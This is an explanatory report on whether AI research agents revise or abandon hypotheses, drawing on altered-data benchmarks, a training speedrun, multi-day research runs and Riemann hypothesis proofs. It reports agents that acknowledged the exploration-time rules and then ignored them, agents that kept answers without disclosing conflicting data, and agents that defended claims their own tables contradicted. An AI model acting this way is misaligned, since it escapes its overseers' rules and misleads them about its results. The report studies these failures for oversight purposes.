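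A further experiment started agents partway through another agent's run. In the two domains where agents had to identify molecules or ions, those that inherited nearly all of a failed run succeeded at most 12% of the time, on tasks that agents normally solved 20% to 80% of the time. The test is harsh, because an agent placed so near the end has little reason to start again. But it supports the earlier worry that agents may find it hard to abandon a mistaken conclusion in their notes.

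Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that models rarely revise their hypotheses partly because of the scientific papers they are trained on. These papers mostly leave out failed tests and abandoned hypotheses, so a model seldom sees how a scientist drops an idea. This explanation is plausible, but the paper argues for it without testing it. There is better evidence for another explanation, that what a model already knows competes with the data it is given.

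### Changing the data behind a question

An agent that answers a scientific question correctly may have analysed the data or may simply have remembered the answer. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, separated the two by editing the data. They used 18 multiple-choice questions about single-cell datasets, which record how active each gene is in each of many individual cells. For every question they chose in advance a statistic that determines which answer the data support. They then made three further versions of the data:

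- In the intact version, they shuffled the order of cells and genes and renamed the samples, which leaves the supported answer unchanged.
- In the withdrawn version, they removed the evidence for the correct answer.
- In the reversed version, they changed the data to support a different option.

One question asks which gene was used as a marker for endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, in the human hamstring tendon. The options are PDGFRB, TRDN, PECAM1 and PAX7. The statistic is a gene's average activity in endothelial cells minus its average in all other cells, and it is largest for PECAM1. To withdraw the evidence, Zhang and Li deleted PECAM1 from the file. To reverse it, they swapped the values of PECAM1 and PAX7 in every cell, so that PAX7 had the pattern of an endothelial marker. Sixteen runs with five models gave these answers:

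| Runs | Original data | PECAM1 deleted | PECAM1 and PAX7 swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (Claude Haiku 4.5) | PECAM1 | PECAM1, but reported that the data can't decide | PAX7 |
| 2 (GPT-5.6 Terra) | PECAM1 | PECAM1 | PAX7 |
| 11 (all the others) | PECAM1 | PECAM1 | PECAM1 |

When Claude Opus 5.5 worked without PECAM1, it noted that the gene "is not in the dataset's gene list" and chose it anyway as "the only option left". The benchmark would have marked this answer as fully correct.

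Across all 18 questions, the three Claude models were right 95% of the time with the data and 83% of the time with only the question and some background. Zhang and Li then calculated a stricter score. To count as correct under it, an agent had to answer correctly on the original data, change its answer or say the data were inconclusive when the evidence was withdrawn, and give the new answer when the evidence was reversed. The Claude models scored 41% on this measure. In the PECAM1 example, all 16 runs were right on the original data, but only the three with Haiku passed the stricter test.

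The 41% combines two failures, and the questions' format explains much of the first. After the evidence was withdrawn, agents said in 35% of runs that the data were not enough to answer the question, but in 84% of those runs they still picked the original answer, since the format required them to choose one. When Zhang and Li added the option "the provided data are insufficient", agents chose it in 57% of runs with withdrawn evidence and never with the original data. An overseer who wants an agent to admit that an experiment was inconclusive should therefore include that as an option.

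When the evidence is reversed, the format is a less plausible explanation for agents' failure to follow it, because the data then support one of the listed options. Agents chose that option in 61% of runs, kept the original answer in 30%, and gave another answer or none in the rest.

To test whether prior knowledge was the cause, Zhang and Li replaced every gene name in ten of the questions with a meaningless code, in both the data and the text. The Claude models' accuracy fell from 87% to 27%, close to guessing, when they had no data, but only from 94% to 91% when they had it. The share of runs that followed reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%. So the agents could already do the analysis, and they mostly accepted its result once they no longer recognized the genes.

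Prior knowledge may also explain why the most accurate models were not the most responsive. Claude Sonnet 5 answered every original question correctly but followed reversed evidence in 52% of runs, while Haiku, the least accurate model, followed it in 72%. With so few models, this pattern could be chance.

### Is it wrong to distrust the data?

A biologist who opened a file in which PAX7 marked endothelial cells would suspect an error, because PECAM1 is a standard marker for these cells and PAX7 is known from muscle stem cells. Suppose the biologist thinks there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the two genes really have exchanged roles in this tissue, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that somebody mixed up the columns. Both would produce the same data, so after seeing the file the biologist should consider a mix-up ten times more likely. The biologist would be right, because Zhang and Li had swapped the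 columns. The question also asks which marker "was used", so PECAM1 is arguably still the right answer whatever the file contains.

Keeping the familiar answer can therefore be reasonable. The experiment with hidden names doesn't show otherwise, because hiding the names removes both the temptation to answer from memory and any good reason to distrust the file. The agents' written comments on the conflict are more informative.

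In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 handled the conflict well. RHO is the gene for the light-sensitive protein in the retina's rod cells, but in the reversed data it was far more active in cone cells. The agent reported this, suggested that "the RHO column looks mis-annotated" and said it was answering from known biology, not from the data. A reader would know what the data showed, what the agent believed and how it explained the difference, and could then check the file.

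But in most of the runs that kept the original answer, the agent never mentioned that the data conflicted with it. The agents usually did signal some doubt. When Zhang and Li asked them to rate how well the data supported their answers, they claimed full support in only 13% of these runs. Distrust also doesn't explain why agents did only slightly better when the reversed data looked biologically ordinary. For instance, no well-founded knowledge rules out a shift in the proportions of different cells in a sample, yet agents followed such reversals only 67% of the time.

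The missing explanation seems a more serious fault than the choice of answer. An overseer can ask the agent both what these data support and what it believes given everything it knows, and require it to explain any difference. This also helps when the agent is right to distrust the result, because the overseer can then investigate the suspected fault in the data.

Using a second model to check the agent may make the problem worse. Zhang and Li gave AI judges the agent's analysis together with the benchmark's original answer. The judges scored a run that followed the reversed data above one that ignored it only about 12% of the time. Telling the judges that a matching answer was not enough, and that the agent's own analysis had to support it, raised this to 73–83%. Real research has no answer key, but an overseer who tells a judge what result to expect could create the same bias.

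The investigations were also very short. The median run on the original data took 30 seconds, so the results may not carry over to agents that work on one direction for days.

### Simulated worlds with altered laws

Chauhan's simulated worlds also test whether agents follow prior knowledge or data, here in physics. In the drag example described earlier, an agent reported the familiar law although its own fit favoured a different exponent. Only one of the five agents that worked on altered drag recovered the altered law, but all five passed a test of predicting new motion. In the example, the familiar law had errors of 0.023 and 0.084 on the two parts of that test, both within the passing limit of 0.10.

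The results differed for gravity, where the altered force is inversely proportional to distance to the power 2.3 instead of 2. Four of five agents found an exponent close to 2.3. The data probably made this easier, because under Newton's law a planet retraces the same ellipse on every orbit. With an exponent of 2.3, standard mechanics implies that the long axis of a nearly circular orbit turns by about 70 degrees per orbit. In one run, the agent cited this turning as its reason for rejecting Newton's law. Only one of the five agents passed the prediction test, perhaps because the effect of a small error in the force's strength builds up over many orbits.

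The study can't establish any effect of prior knowledge, because Chauhan had graded only 22 of the 60 planned trials and just two of those used familiar laws. Two trials are too few to show whether agents give up a familiar law when the evidence against it is obvious and keep it when the evidence is subtle, which would be sensible under Bayes' rule. They are also too few to show how much worse agents do when a law is unfamiliar. Chauhan had also not finished checking whether the drag data could distinguish the two laws. If they could not, choosing the simpler law was reasonable, provided that the agent also reported what its own fit had found.

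*SciGame* (Zhao, He and colleagues, October 2026) reports a larger test on newer models. It used 20 well-known scientific laws and 24 relations from papers published between April and September 2026, along with an altered version of each. In one setting, the agent saw both versions and had to work out which one governed the simulation. In the other, it had to find the law without being given any candidates.

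GPT-6 Astra identified the altered version of a well-known law in 88% of runs when given both versions and four observations. When it had to work out the altered law from four observations alone, it never recovered the exact formula, and neither did any of the other eight models. The models recovered the original laws in 59% of runs on average. Letting agents choose their own experiments raised the best score on the altered laws to only 1.7%.

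Zhao and colleagues interpret this as a sign that familiar knowledge interferes. It may, but two of their other results suggest that the altered laws are also simply harder to find. First, scores also fell for relations from recent papers, from 21% for the originals to 9% for the altered versions. The models could hardly have memorized those originals, because the papers appeared after the models' reported training cutoffs. Second, nearly half of GPT-6 Astra's failures were failures to recover the exact equation, and the strongest models tended to fit the data with polynomials, which are sums of powers of the variables. An agent that submits a polynomial has abandoned the familiar law without finding the right replacement.

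### When there is nothing to remember

*Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents reason well when prior knowledge can't interfere. It used 60 artificial organisms, each with 20 invented genes connected in a hidden network. Every organism had one fault, such as a gene stuck at high activity. The agent could raise or lower a gene's activity, or block the gene, and observe three traits. It then had to name the fault, and then propose a treatment.

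The agents were better at treating the faults than at identifying them. On the 20 organisms of medium difficulty, Claude Opus 4.6 restored healthy traits every time but named the right fault in only 55% of cases. This is possible because changing a gene further along the network can compensate for a fault elsewhere. An AI research agent could likewise fix a training method while being wrong about why it had failed, so a successful fix doesn't prove that the diagnosis was right.

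Wrong diagnoses were rarely due to a lack of evidence. When experiments could distinguish an organism's true fault from a rival explanation that fitted the first observations, agents ran at least one such experiment in 91% of sessions. They still named the right fault in only 30% of those sessions. One agent suspected a gene called G008 and tested it in three ways. Each result favoured the true fault, but after 14 more experiments the agent still blamed G008. The agent's treatment worked despite the wrong diagnosis.

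Gogleva and colleagues then looked for the step where the reasoning failed by giving seven models the same experimental records with different amounts of help. When given the two possible faults and what each predicted for every experiment, the models picked the right fault 88% to 100% of the time. When given only the two faults, they picked the right one 51% to 74% of the time. The models could find a decisive result in a long record and revise their conclusions because of it, but they often could not work out what each fault predicted, so they didn't recognize the result as decisive.

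This also explains why hiding the gene names helped so much in Zhang and Li's test. Their questions, such as which gene is most active in a certain type of cell, required only one simple comparison. In the artificial organisms, an agent must trace the effects of a fault through a network that it has not fully mapped. Agents may therefore ignore contrary evidence for at least two reasons, and removing familiar names would address only one of them. To address the other, an overseer can have the agent write down, before each experiment, what every competing explanation predicts. The agent may still get the predictions wrong, but the overseer can check them before the result is known.

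The models also made the opposite mistake in the same tests. Gogleva and colleagues included 43 results that could not separate the two explanations, because their predictions differed by less than the measurement noise. The models recognized this only 30% to 53% of the time, and otherwise they usually chose the explanation whose prediction was slightly closer to the result. When they had a working hypothesis to defend, they abandoned it because of such a result in 5 to 13 of the 43 cases. An agent that does this after a training run could drop a good method over a difference that another random seed would reverse.

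Agents that both raised and lowered the activity of the faulty gene named the fault correctly 71% of the time, compared with 4% for those that changed it in only one direction. This doesn't prove that testing in both directions helps, because agents that already suspected the right gene may have tested it more thoroughly. The models tested were not the newest (the best was Claude Opus 4.6), so current agents may do better.

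Tests with artificial organisms and edited files don't show how often agents make such mistakes in real research. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) examined eight systems on 100 research tasks and found that in most failures, the contrary evidence was already in the agent's own files. Unsupported claims were about equally common in all eight systems. Eulig's *Position* (2026) describes an agent searching for a measurement to distinguish kinds of particle. The researcher had planted a false belief in its instructions, which the agent rejected because of the evidence. The agent then chose a different measurement and defended it with three claims that its own tables contradicted. Four of 15 agents defended their choices with physics that conflicted with their data.

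Staw's students also found it easier to give up a decision that somebody else had made. One agent is far too few to establish that AI agents share this tendency, but an overseer can still guard against it. Before accepting a report, the overseer can have a new agent that did not propose the idea check each claim against the files from the run.

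## Records of AI research runs that lasted for days

A typical agent in Zhang and Li's tests finished in about 30 seconds, so it never had to decide whether a failure on the first day should still count on the third. Other researchers have let agents work for days and published records of the runs. These runs are closer to real research, but they have no preset right answer, so it is often unclear whether an agent gave up an idea too early or kept to a plan too long.

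### A contest to train a small model in fewer steps

In August 2026, Prime Intellect published the results of 153 runs in which 18 language models worked alone on the same task. Each agent got a program that trains a small language model with 124 million parameters. The agent had to change the program so that the model reached a loss of 3.28 on unseen text in as few training steps as possible. The original program takes 3,290 steps, and the best human entry reportedly takes 2,600. The agents knew that a better method existed, but had no internet access and had to find every improvement themselves. Most of the useful changes were to the optimizer, the part of the program that determines how each step changes the model's weights.

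A lucky seed can make a recipe look like an improvement, so Prime Intellect required the agent to train each recipe eight times before it counted as a record. The agent could not change the seeds, and the average loss had to be below 3.27859 instead of 3.28. A recipe would pass by luck alone about once in a thousand attempts. This implies that the losses from single runs of the same recipe have a standard deviation of about 0.0013.

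Suppose a change really lowers the loss by 0.001. With this much noise, an agent that runs the old and new recipes once each, on different seeds, will see the new one do worse about 29% of the time. Three seeds for each recipe reduce that to 17%, and eight reduce it to 6%.

The models mostly found the same good ideas, but according to Prime Intellect, they differed in how they ran experiments and what they concluded from the results. Weaker models dropped whole families of ideas after a single seed, treated crashes in their own code as proof that an idea was bad, and discarded gains too small to set a record by themselves. Grok 4.5 twice dropped row normalization, a useful idea that evens out the sizes of the rows in a weight update, because of its own scaling bugs.

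Stronger models were more careful about noise. The agents' instructions included a noise estimate that was slightly too high. In 62 of roughly 100 runs, the agent measured the noise instead of trusting this estimate, and those runs were concentrated near the top of the results. In 42 runs, the agent also discovered that the same recipe gives slightly different losses even on the same seed, because GPU calculations are not perfectly repeatable. This variation is much smaller than the variation between seeds, so an agent that compares two recipes on the same seed can detect smaller differences with the same compute. However, a gain on one seed may not carry over to others.

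The stronger models repeated borderline tests on three seeds, and used eight only when their estimate of the noise suggested it was worthwhile. They also went back to ideas that had failed. A change to the optimizer is always tested together with the rest of the recipe, which is an auxiliary assumption in Duhem's terms, so an old failure counted for less once the recipe changed. Claude Opus 5 set a new record by retuning β₂, the setting that controls how quickly the optimizer forgets the size of earlier gradients, under a new recipe. Claude Fable 5 tried pairs of changes that made the result worse separately but better together, and one late retest saved 31 steps.

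After adding a new component, these models also retested the earlier successful ones by removing each in turn. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, deleted two components that had produced its previous record because a new form of normalization had made them useless.

Kimi K3 also provided a good example of how to give up an idea. It tried an existing optimizer, SOAP, and the first run ended at a loss of 4.788, compared with about 3.309 for the usual optimizer. Before giving up on SOAP, K3 reproduced the failure on a toy problem and found that the updates pointed almost at right angles to the gradient they were supposed to follow. This happened because K3's code carried over a running average incorrectly whenever the optimizer changed its coordinates. Fixing the bug lowered the loss to 3.571, which was still far too high, so K3 rejected SOAP. The repaired version may have needed different settings,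 but K3 had much better grounds for stopping than after the first run.

DeepSeek V4 Pro gave a low priority to a family of optimizers called PSGD after one version crashed in the agent's simulation and two more never ran. Prime Intellect presents this as a way of avoiding a compute-heavy run. It did save computing time, but a crash in a simulation the agent wrote itself is weak evidence against PSGD.

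Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* lists the best run of every model. These are some of them:

| Model | Steps needed after 24 hours | Steps needed at the end | Share of the gap to the human record closed | Days of agent time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 81.7% | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 53.6% | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 (best harness) | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52.2% | 3.6 |
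| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 39.4% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 35.9% | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | 3,160 | 3,120 | 24.6% | 2.7 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 3,240 | 3,232 | 8.4% | 3.7 |

Some agents gained much more from extra time than others. Fable 5 saved another 284 steps after its first day, or about 37 a day. Muse Spark 1.1 saved eight steps in 2.7 more days. An overseer watching only the recent rate of progress, as Laudan's account suggests, would have stopped Muse Spark early and let Fable 5 continue, and on these figures both decisions would have been right.

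Smaller differences in the table mean little, because two runs of the same model in the same harness typically ended up about 54 steps apart after 24 hours of agent time, 43 apart after 100 experiments and 40 apart after 300,000 tokens of output. Fable 5's 35-step lead over Opus 5 after one day could be luck, and so could the 44-step difference between Kimi K3's results in two harnesses.

Prime Intellect started at least three runs for most models, compared them after about a day, and continued only the most promising one. If 54 steps is the typical gap between two runs, the best of three will be about 40 steps ahead of the average run, so the table's results for most models are somewhat better than an overseer should expect from a single run. The procedure is also a rule for abandoning runs, but nobody can say how well it worked because the abandoned runs weren't continued to see whether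 they would catch up.

The models with good habits also got good results, but the habits may not have caused them. A model that measures noise carefully is probably also better at writing code and choosing experiments. Prime Intellect did not isolate the effect of the habits by giving one model two different sets of rules for handling failures. The task also rewards persistence in making small improvements, because they add up. None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method.

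### Six days on an open question

After every experiment, an agent in the speedrun gets a number that shows whether it is making progress. Most research has no such number. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, published the same month by a team led from Princeton University, describes what agents did without one. The team took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 in a harness called OpenClaw. Each agent had five days, later extended to six, with $3,000 for model fees, rented GPUs and access to the web. The people who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing them for a leading conference.

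One question was about the personas that language models can adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is receiving data unlike what it received before. The first paper got 2 out of 6, a "Reject", and the second got 1, a "Strong Reject". The agents handled the engineering well, including hundreds of GPU-hours of experiments. The graders recognized some of their own early ideas in the agents' plans, but the agents went wrong in what they did with those ideas.

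The agent working on personas planned to spend about 42 hours on exploration, comparing three methods. It tested the first, got some basic positive results, skipped the other two and ended its exploration after five hours. It had also set out to show that traits a model learned in training would spread to behaviour it had not been trained on, but it dropped this claim after one early test showed no such effect.

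The agent then put far more work into its negative finding. It repeated the result on models of several sizes, at about seven GPU-hours per seed, and on a model from a second family. Later, an AI reviewer prompted it to run stronger tests, including a comparison with a rival method given the same training budget. That comparison overturned the paper's main claim. Repeating an experiment on more models cannot reveal an unfair comparison if every repetition includes it. The scientists in Dunbar's laboratories searched for faults mainly when a result surprised them. This agent seems to have checked the wrong result most carefully, since the early null result that ended its most ambitious idea needed checking more than anything else.

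The agent working on tabular data considered and rejected six approaches within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. It then changed its goal and argued that the kind of detector it had been looking for could not exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this "a huge leap". If one of the six approaches did work, and the agent's test of it had a 40% chance of showing that, the agent would still have rejected all six 60% of the time. Its tests mostly used real tables with artificial changes. It used naturally shifted data only at the end, to support a conclusion it had already reached.

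Both agents dropped their hypotheses quickly but then kept to their plans for days. They sent their drafts to AI reviewers, including a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper. That copy never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. The agents narrowed their claims and added caveats in response, but neither started again with a different approach. They rarely started a fresh copy of the model that knew nothing of the failed attempts, though they could have. David Africa, who graded the paper on personas, noticed that every time the agent dropped a hypothesis, it moved on to a narrower and duller one.

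It is unclear whether the rejections alone should have changed the agents' minds. A reviewer that rejects every paper provides no evidence about any particular one, and the team acknowledges that it cannot tell whether the AI reviewers were recognizing bad work or rejecting everything. But the reviews also contained specific criticisms, many of which the human graders later made independently. One AI review pointed out that the failure of six hand-designed statistics does not show that nothing else would work, and the agent could have acted on this objection. The agents also gave too much weight to the one outside reviewing tool that had recommended accepting early drafts.

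Agents in pilot runs had committed to an approach too early, so the team had added a gate that did not allow the agent to start writing for 48 hours unless a second copy of the model judged that it had explored enough. The agents acknowledged the rules about exploration time at the start and later ignored them. Even if they had obeyed, the gate would probably have achieved little, because it restricted only writing. An agent could settle on a method in hour five and keep testing it until hour 48 without breaking a rule.

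The agents did not stop exploring for lack of money, since both spent less than half of their $3,000. The team then repeated the task on tabular data with a different model and harness, GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex. This agent made the opposite mistake and spent all $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It went from one hypothesis to another for most of that time and scaled up a candidate only when most of the money was gone. Its experiments were also too underpowered to show which idea deserved more work, so exploring for longer did not lead to a new contribution.

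Two questions and five runs, including the pilots, are too few to show how often agents behave like this. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own preferred answers to the questions. Some of the team's leaders disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. The task also required a paper and gave the agents no option to report that the work had failed, which may have pushed them towards writing up negative results. Zhang and Li's agents likewise admitted much more often that the evidence was insufficient once they were allowed to give that answer.

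The team also used Opus 4.8 for these tasks rather than the stronger Fable 5, which it had no access to. In the speedrun, Opus 4.8 closed 39% of the gap, less than half of what Fable 5 closed. A stronger model may also make better decisions about open questions, but the speedrun does not show this because the agent could always check its judgement against the loss.

### Encouragement after 650 failures

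The same month, Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, described a run that went much better after a person told the agent to continue. The agent was working on the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeta function. The points where this function equals zero, called its zeros, determine how the prime numbers are distributed. The hypothesis states that all the zeros that matter for the primes lie on one vertical line. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of them do.

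Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas and none worked. Sumner told it to try again. In a second session, Claude spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which wrote hundreds of small programs, ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed each other's work. Sumner's messages were mostly variants of "keep going" and "believe in yourself". Claude did not prove the hypothesis, but it combined recent work by several mathematicians with a paper from 2000 to prove that at least 67.2% of the zeros lie on the line.

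Claude persisted with the problem here but dropped 650 ideas that failed. It succeeded with a new combination, and on a different question from the one Sumner had asked. If every idea had the same independent chance of working, 650 failures in a row would make any chance above about 0.5% implausible, and an overseer might reasonably have stopped on that basis. But the second session went much deeper into the mathematics, so the failures in the first were weak evidence about whether it would succeed.

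Sumner's messages contained no mathematics, so they could not have made any particular idea more likely to be true. Anthropic thinks they helped Claude overcome its initial doubt that it could make progress, and suggests that Claude had learned from its training data that open problems are hard and that AI is limited. An agent that underestimates its chances for that reason will stop too soon. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reproduces a forecast that fits this explanation. Around the time a proof appeared, Claude put the chance of one within 40 days at 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. One wrong forecast does not prove a general bias, and most human forecasters were also far too pessimistic.

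A simpler explanation is that Claude learned from Sumner's instruction to continue that he was willing to pay for more attempts. Claude's confidence need not have changed. An agent that stops because it thinks further work isn't worth the money can sensibly resume when it learns that its overseer disagrees. The second session also used many more subagents, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the encouragement.

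The results were less encouraging when the Princeton team gave its two agents another 24 hours. Both had declared their papers finished, although their own reviewers still rejected them. The agent working on personas tested a new method for nine hours on three GPUs, and it failed decisively. The other agent revised its paper and got another "Weak Reject". As in the "believe in yourself" case, people prolonged runs that the agents had been ready to end.

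Encouragement was also relatively safe in Sumner's case because other people and programs could check the result. Claude's subagents looked for counterexamples and re-proved the result from scratch, and two mathematicians at Anthropic studied the paper. Claude and another employee also wrote a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. If Claude had found nothing, the company would have lost only the cost of the tokens. In an experimental science, encouraging an agent to keep going also raises the risk of a false positive, unless the overseer corrects for the number of attempts.

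Anthropic used similar encouragement that August in a run that produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A team of Claude agents worked for eleven days. People occasionally offered encouragement or commented on priorities, but the only mathematics they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. Persisting was a much easier decision than it was for the Riemann hypothesis, because mathematicians had proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s and the only doubt was whether the agents could produce a checked proof.

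### Who chose the direction of the later proof

Anthropic wrote in August that it did not expect Claude's techniques to lead to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In October, OpenAI published a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that the zeros stay a fixed distance from the edge of the region where they could lie. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), human experts had unpacked this proof, unlike other recent proofs by AI. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, one of the two Anthropic mathematicians who had checked the August result, announced that he and Claude had proved the full hypothesis and a generalization of it, apparently by a different route from the August work.

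Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean. The organizations that maintain Lean and its mathematics library confirmed it the next day. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate check of all 175,187 files, which also found no errors.

The code shows that the theorem is true, but not how the two of them found the proof. The main evidence for that is the note Alpöge published with it, which Mowshowitz quotes at length. Alpöge writes that he had the pair working on "combining two quite different ideas" that occurred together in a simpler setting, and that he guided them to the right analogous situation for the real problem. He writes that Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line".

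Alpöge gives one example of what he describes as tens of contributions from Claude. Mathematicians proved a version of the hypothesis for simpler objects long ago, and one proof of it relies on multiplicity, or counting the same point several times. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. The new proof imitates multiplicity with a long chain of transformations called theta lifts. Claude suggested that, for a sum over the primes up to X, the length of the chain should be the square root of X.

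By this account, the human chose the direction and the model found decisive steps within it. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarizes the note in much the same way. But the division of work is less clear in places. Alpöge writes that the ideas from the simpler setting "led us" to consider chains of theta lifts, without saying which of them thought of this. He calls one of those ideas new and shocking, and it may have come from him, from Claude or from somebody else's work.

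Other observers agree that Alpöge mattered but differ on how much. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* says that the result seems to have required his expertise, unlike other recent results by AI. According to Torres (2026), in *No. 035*, the same magazine contrasted Alpöge's months of guided work with Claude with OpenAI's October release of 377 results, most of which came from a single prompt. In the blog post *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist Persiflage (2026) credits Alpöge with unusual success in using AI to prove theorems. Persiflage does not know how much of this is due to skill and how much to access to better models and more computing power, but guesses "surely some of both".

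There is also reason to read the note with care, since Alpöge works for the company that sells Claude and was writing in celebration. One expert told Quanta Magazine that the mathematical passages made no sense. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge also wrote that a written version would run to more than 250,000 pages, then later admitted that this was a joke and the real figure was about 60,000. These problems don't make his account of the direction false, and his claim that he chose it himself is somewhat more credible because he had more reason to exaggerate Claude's part than his own.

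Alpöge's timeline of the advances covers 41 days, from OpenAI's announcement about a related technique on 6 October to 16 November. The proof therefore did not come from holding on to one failing idea for years. If OpenAI's result supplied part of the method, as its place in the timeline suggests, the direction became promising because of work done elsewhere. The better agents in the speedrun similarly returned to failed ideas after the recipe had changed. An overseer who shelves a direction could note what would have to change to make it worth reopening.

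### What would have happened if the agents had stopped

None of these runs has a matched run in which an overseer told the agent to stop and spend the rest of the budget on something else. In most of them, the agent was instead told to continue. Prime Intellect told agents in a standing message to "never stop, never ask for input", and the harness repeated the message when a model got stuck. The Princeton team's second harness restarted the agent whenever it finished with time and money left. In PostTrainBench, a test in which agents train small language models, somebody had to tell GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped early, according to the organizers. These runs therefore provide little evidence about how long agents would persist if left to decide for themselves, or whether their decisions to stop would have been good.

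Testing whether an instruction such as "keep going" helps would take many runs. The gaps in the speedrun imply that repeated runs of one model vary with a standard deviation of about 48 steps after a day. An 80% chance of detecting a 30-step benefit would therefore require about 40 runs with the instruction and 40 without it. At eight GPUs for a day each, that is 640 GPU-days. Prime Intellect's 153 runs average fewer than nine per model.

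Rare successes are even harder to study. Even if encouragement raised the chance of a result like the 67.2% bound from 5% to 20%, detecting the effect would take more than 70 attempts with encouragement and more than 70 without. Sumner made one attempt, and people heard about it because it worked. If other employees encouraged Claude through fifty hard problems and got nothing, Sumner's result would be much weaker evidence that encouragement helps. Histories of stubborn scientists have the same problem, since the successes are more likely to be recorded. The speedrun is better evidence in this respect, because Prime Intellect set out to test every model and published the poor results along with the good ones.

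An overseer can collect a little of the missing evidence during ordinary work. When an agent proposes to drop a direction, the overseer can let it move on, then give a second agent a copy of its files and a small, fixed budget to continue. Most of these continued runs will probably show that the first agent was right to stop. If one in ten produces a worthwhile result, the overseer can weigh the value of those results against the total budget for all the continued runs to decide whether the first agent gives up too soon.

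## Rules for giving up that are built into AI research systems

Agents in these long runs rarely ended a whole project on their own, but they dropped individual ideas many times a day. The harness influences which ideas they drop and whether they can return to them. Any system that runs many experiments needs a rule for choosing what to build on next. An idea that this rule keeps passing over gets no further tests, even if nobody designed it as a rule for giving up.

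Some good ideas are easy to lose in this way. Suppose a training recipe reaches a loss of 3.750. A higher learning rate makes training unstable and raises the loss to 3.770. Normalizing the weight updates slows learning and raises the loss to 3.765. Together the two changes lower the loss to 3.730, because the normalization keeps the faster training stable. An agent that tests them one at a time sees two failures. These numbers are invented, but Claude Fable 5 found real pairs like this in the speedrun.

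### Keeping only what improves the score

The simplest rule is the one in autoresearch, a small program that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026. An agent edits the script that trains a small language model. The codebase guide *Autoresearch* describes each cycle:

1. The agent thinks of a change, such as a deeper model, and edits the script.
2. It saves the new version and trains the model for five minutes.
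3. It reads the score, a measure of the model's loss on unseen text.
4. If the score has improved, the agent keeps the new version and builds on it. Otherwise it restores the old version and writes "discard" in a log.

When a script crashes, the agent in Karpathy's autoresearch program tries a few fixes and then gives up on the change, according to the summary *karpathy/autoresearch*. The program's instructions also tell the agent never to stop, so it can abandon an idea but not the project. Garry's List reports that the agent kept 15 of 83 changes in the run Karpathy showed when he released the program.

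In the example, the agent tries the higher learning rate, sees a worse score and restores the old script. It then does the same with the normalization. It could still try both together, but the word "discard" gives it no reason to choose this pair over any other. Karpathy's agent discarded 68 changes, which form 2,278 pairs, and testing every pair for five minutes would take nearly eight days. A log entry such as "training became unstable" would have narrowed the choice.

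The rule also becomes stricter as the run goes on, because the agent compares each new change with the best score so far, and part of that score is luck. Suppose ten changes in a row have no effect. The best score among those ten runs and the original will on average be about 1.6 standard deviations better than the script's true average. A change that helps by one standard deviation would beat a fresh run of the old script about 76% of the time, but it would beat that best score only about 30% of the time. An overseer can prevent this by having the agent rerun the current best version now and then. The same luck can inflate the final gain. Fortune (2026) reports that Tobi Lütke, the head of Shopify, got a 19% improvement from 37 overnight experiments, and some of that might disappear in a rerun.

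### Tree search with a limit on repairs

*The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that keeps several versions of an experiment as nodes in a tree and creates new nodes by repairing or refining old ones. It works through four stages: getting a prototype to run, tuning its settings, carrying out the main research idea, and removing components to see which ones matter.

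A node counts as buggy if its code crashes or if a second model finds fault with its plots. With the published settings, the system repairs buggy nodes before it refines working ones, but makes at most three repairs in a row. Each experiment can run for up to an hour. The first stage allows 21 nodes, and each later stage allows 12. *AutoMind* (2025), a similar system for data science, marks a node as "dead" when it reaches the repair limit and never selects it again.

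A limit on repair attempts is reasonable, but reaching it is only weak evidence about the idea. If each repair has a 30% chance of working, all three attempts will fail 34% of the time, however good the idea is. An overseer should therefore treat an idea marked "dead" for this reason as untested.

At the end of each stage, a language model picks the best node and the system carries only that one forward. The system also reruns the winner, with three seeds by default according to *Inside the Autonomous AI Scientist Featured in Nature*. The reruns can show that the winner did well by luck, but a good version that did badly by chance is dropped without a rerun. The prompts published in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), a later paper on the system, instruct the model that looks for problems to "never criticize the lack of statistical rigor" because a later step will deal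 with it, but by then the system has already dropped the other nodes.

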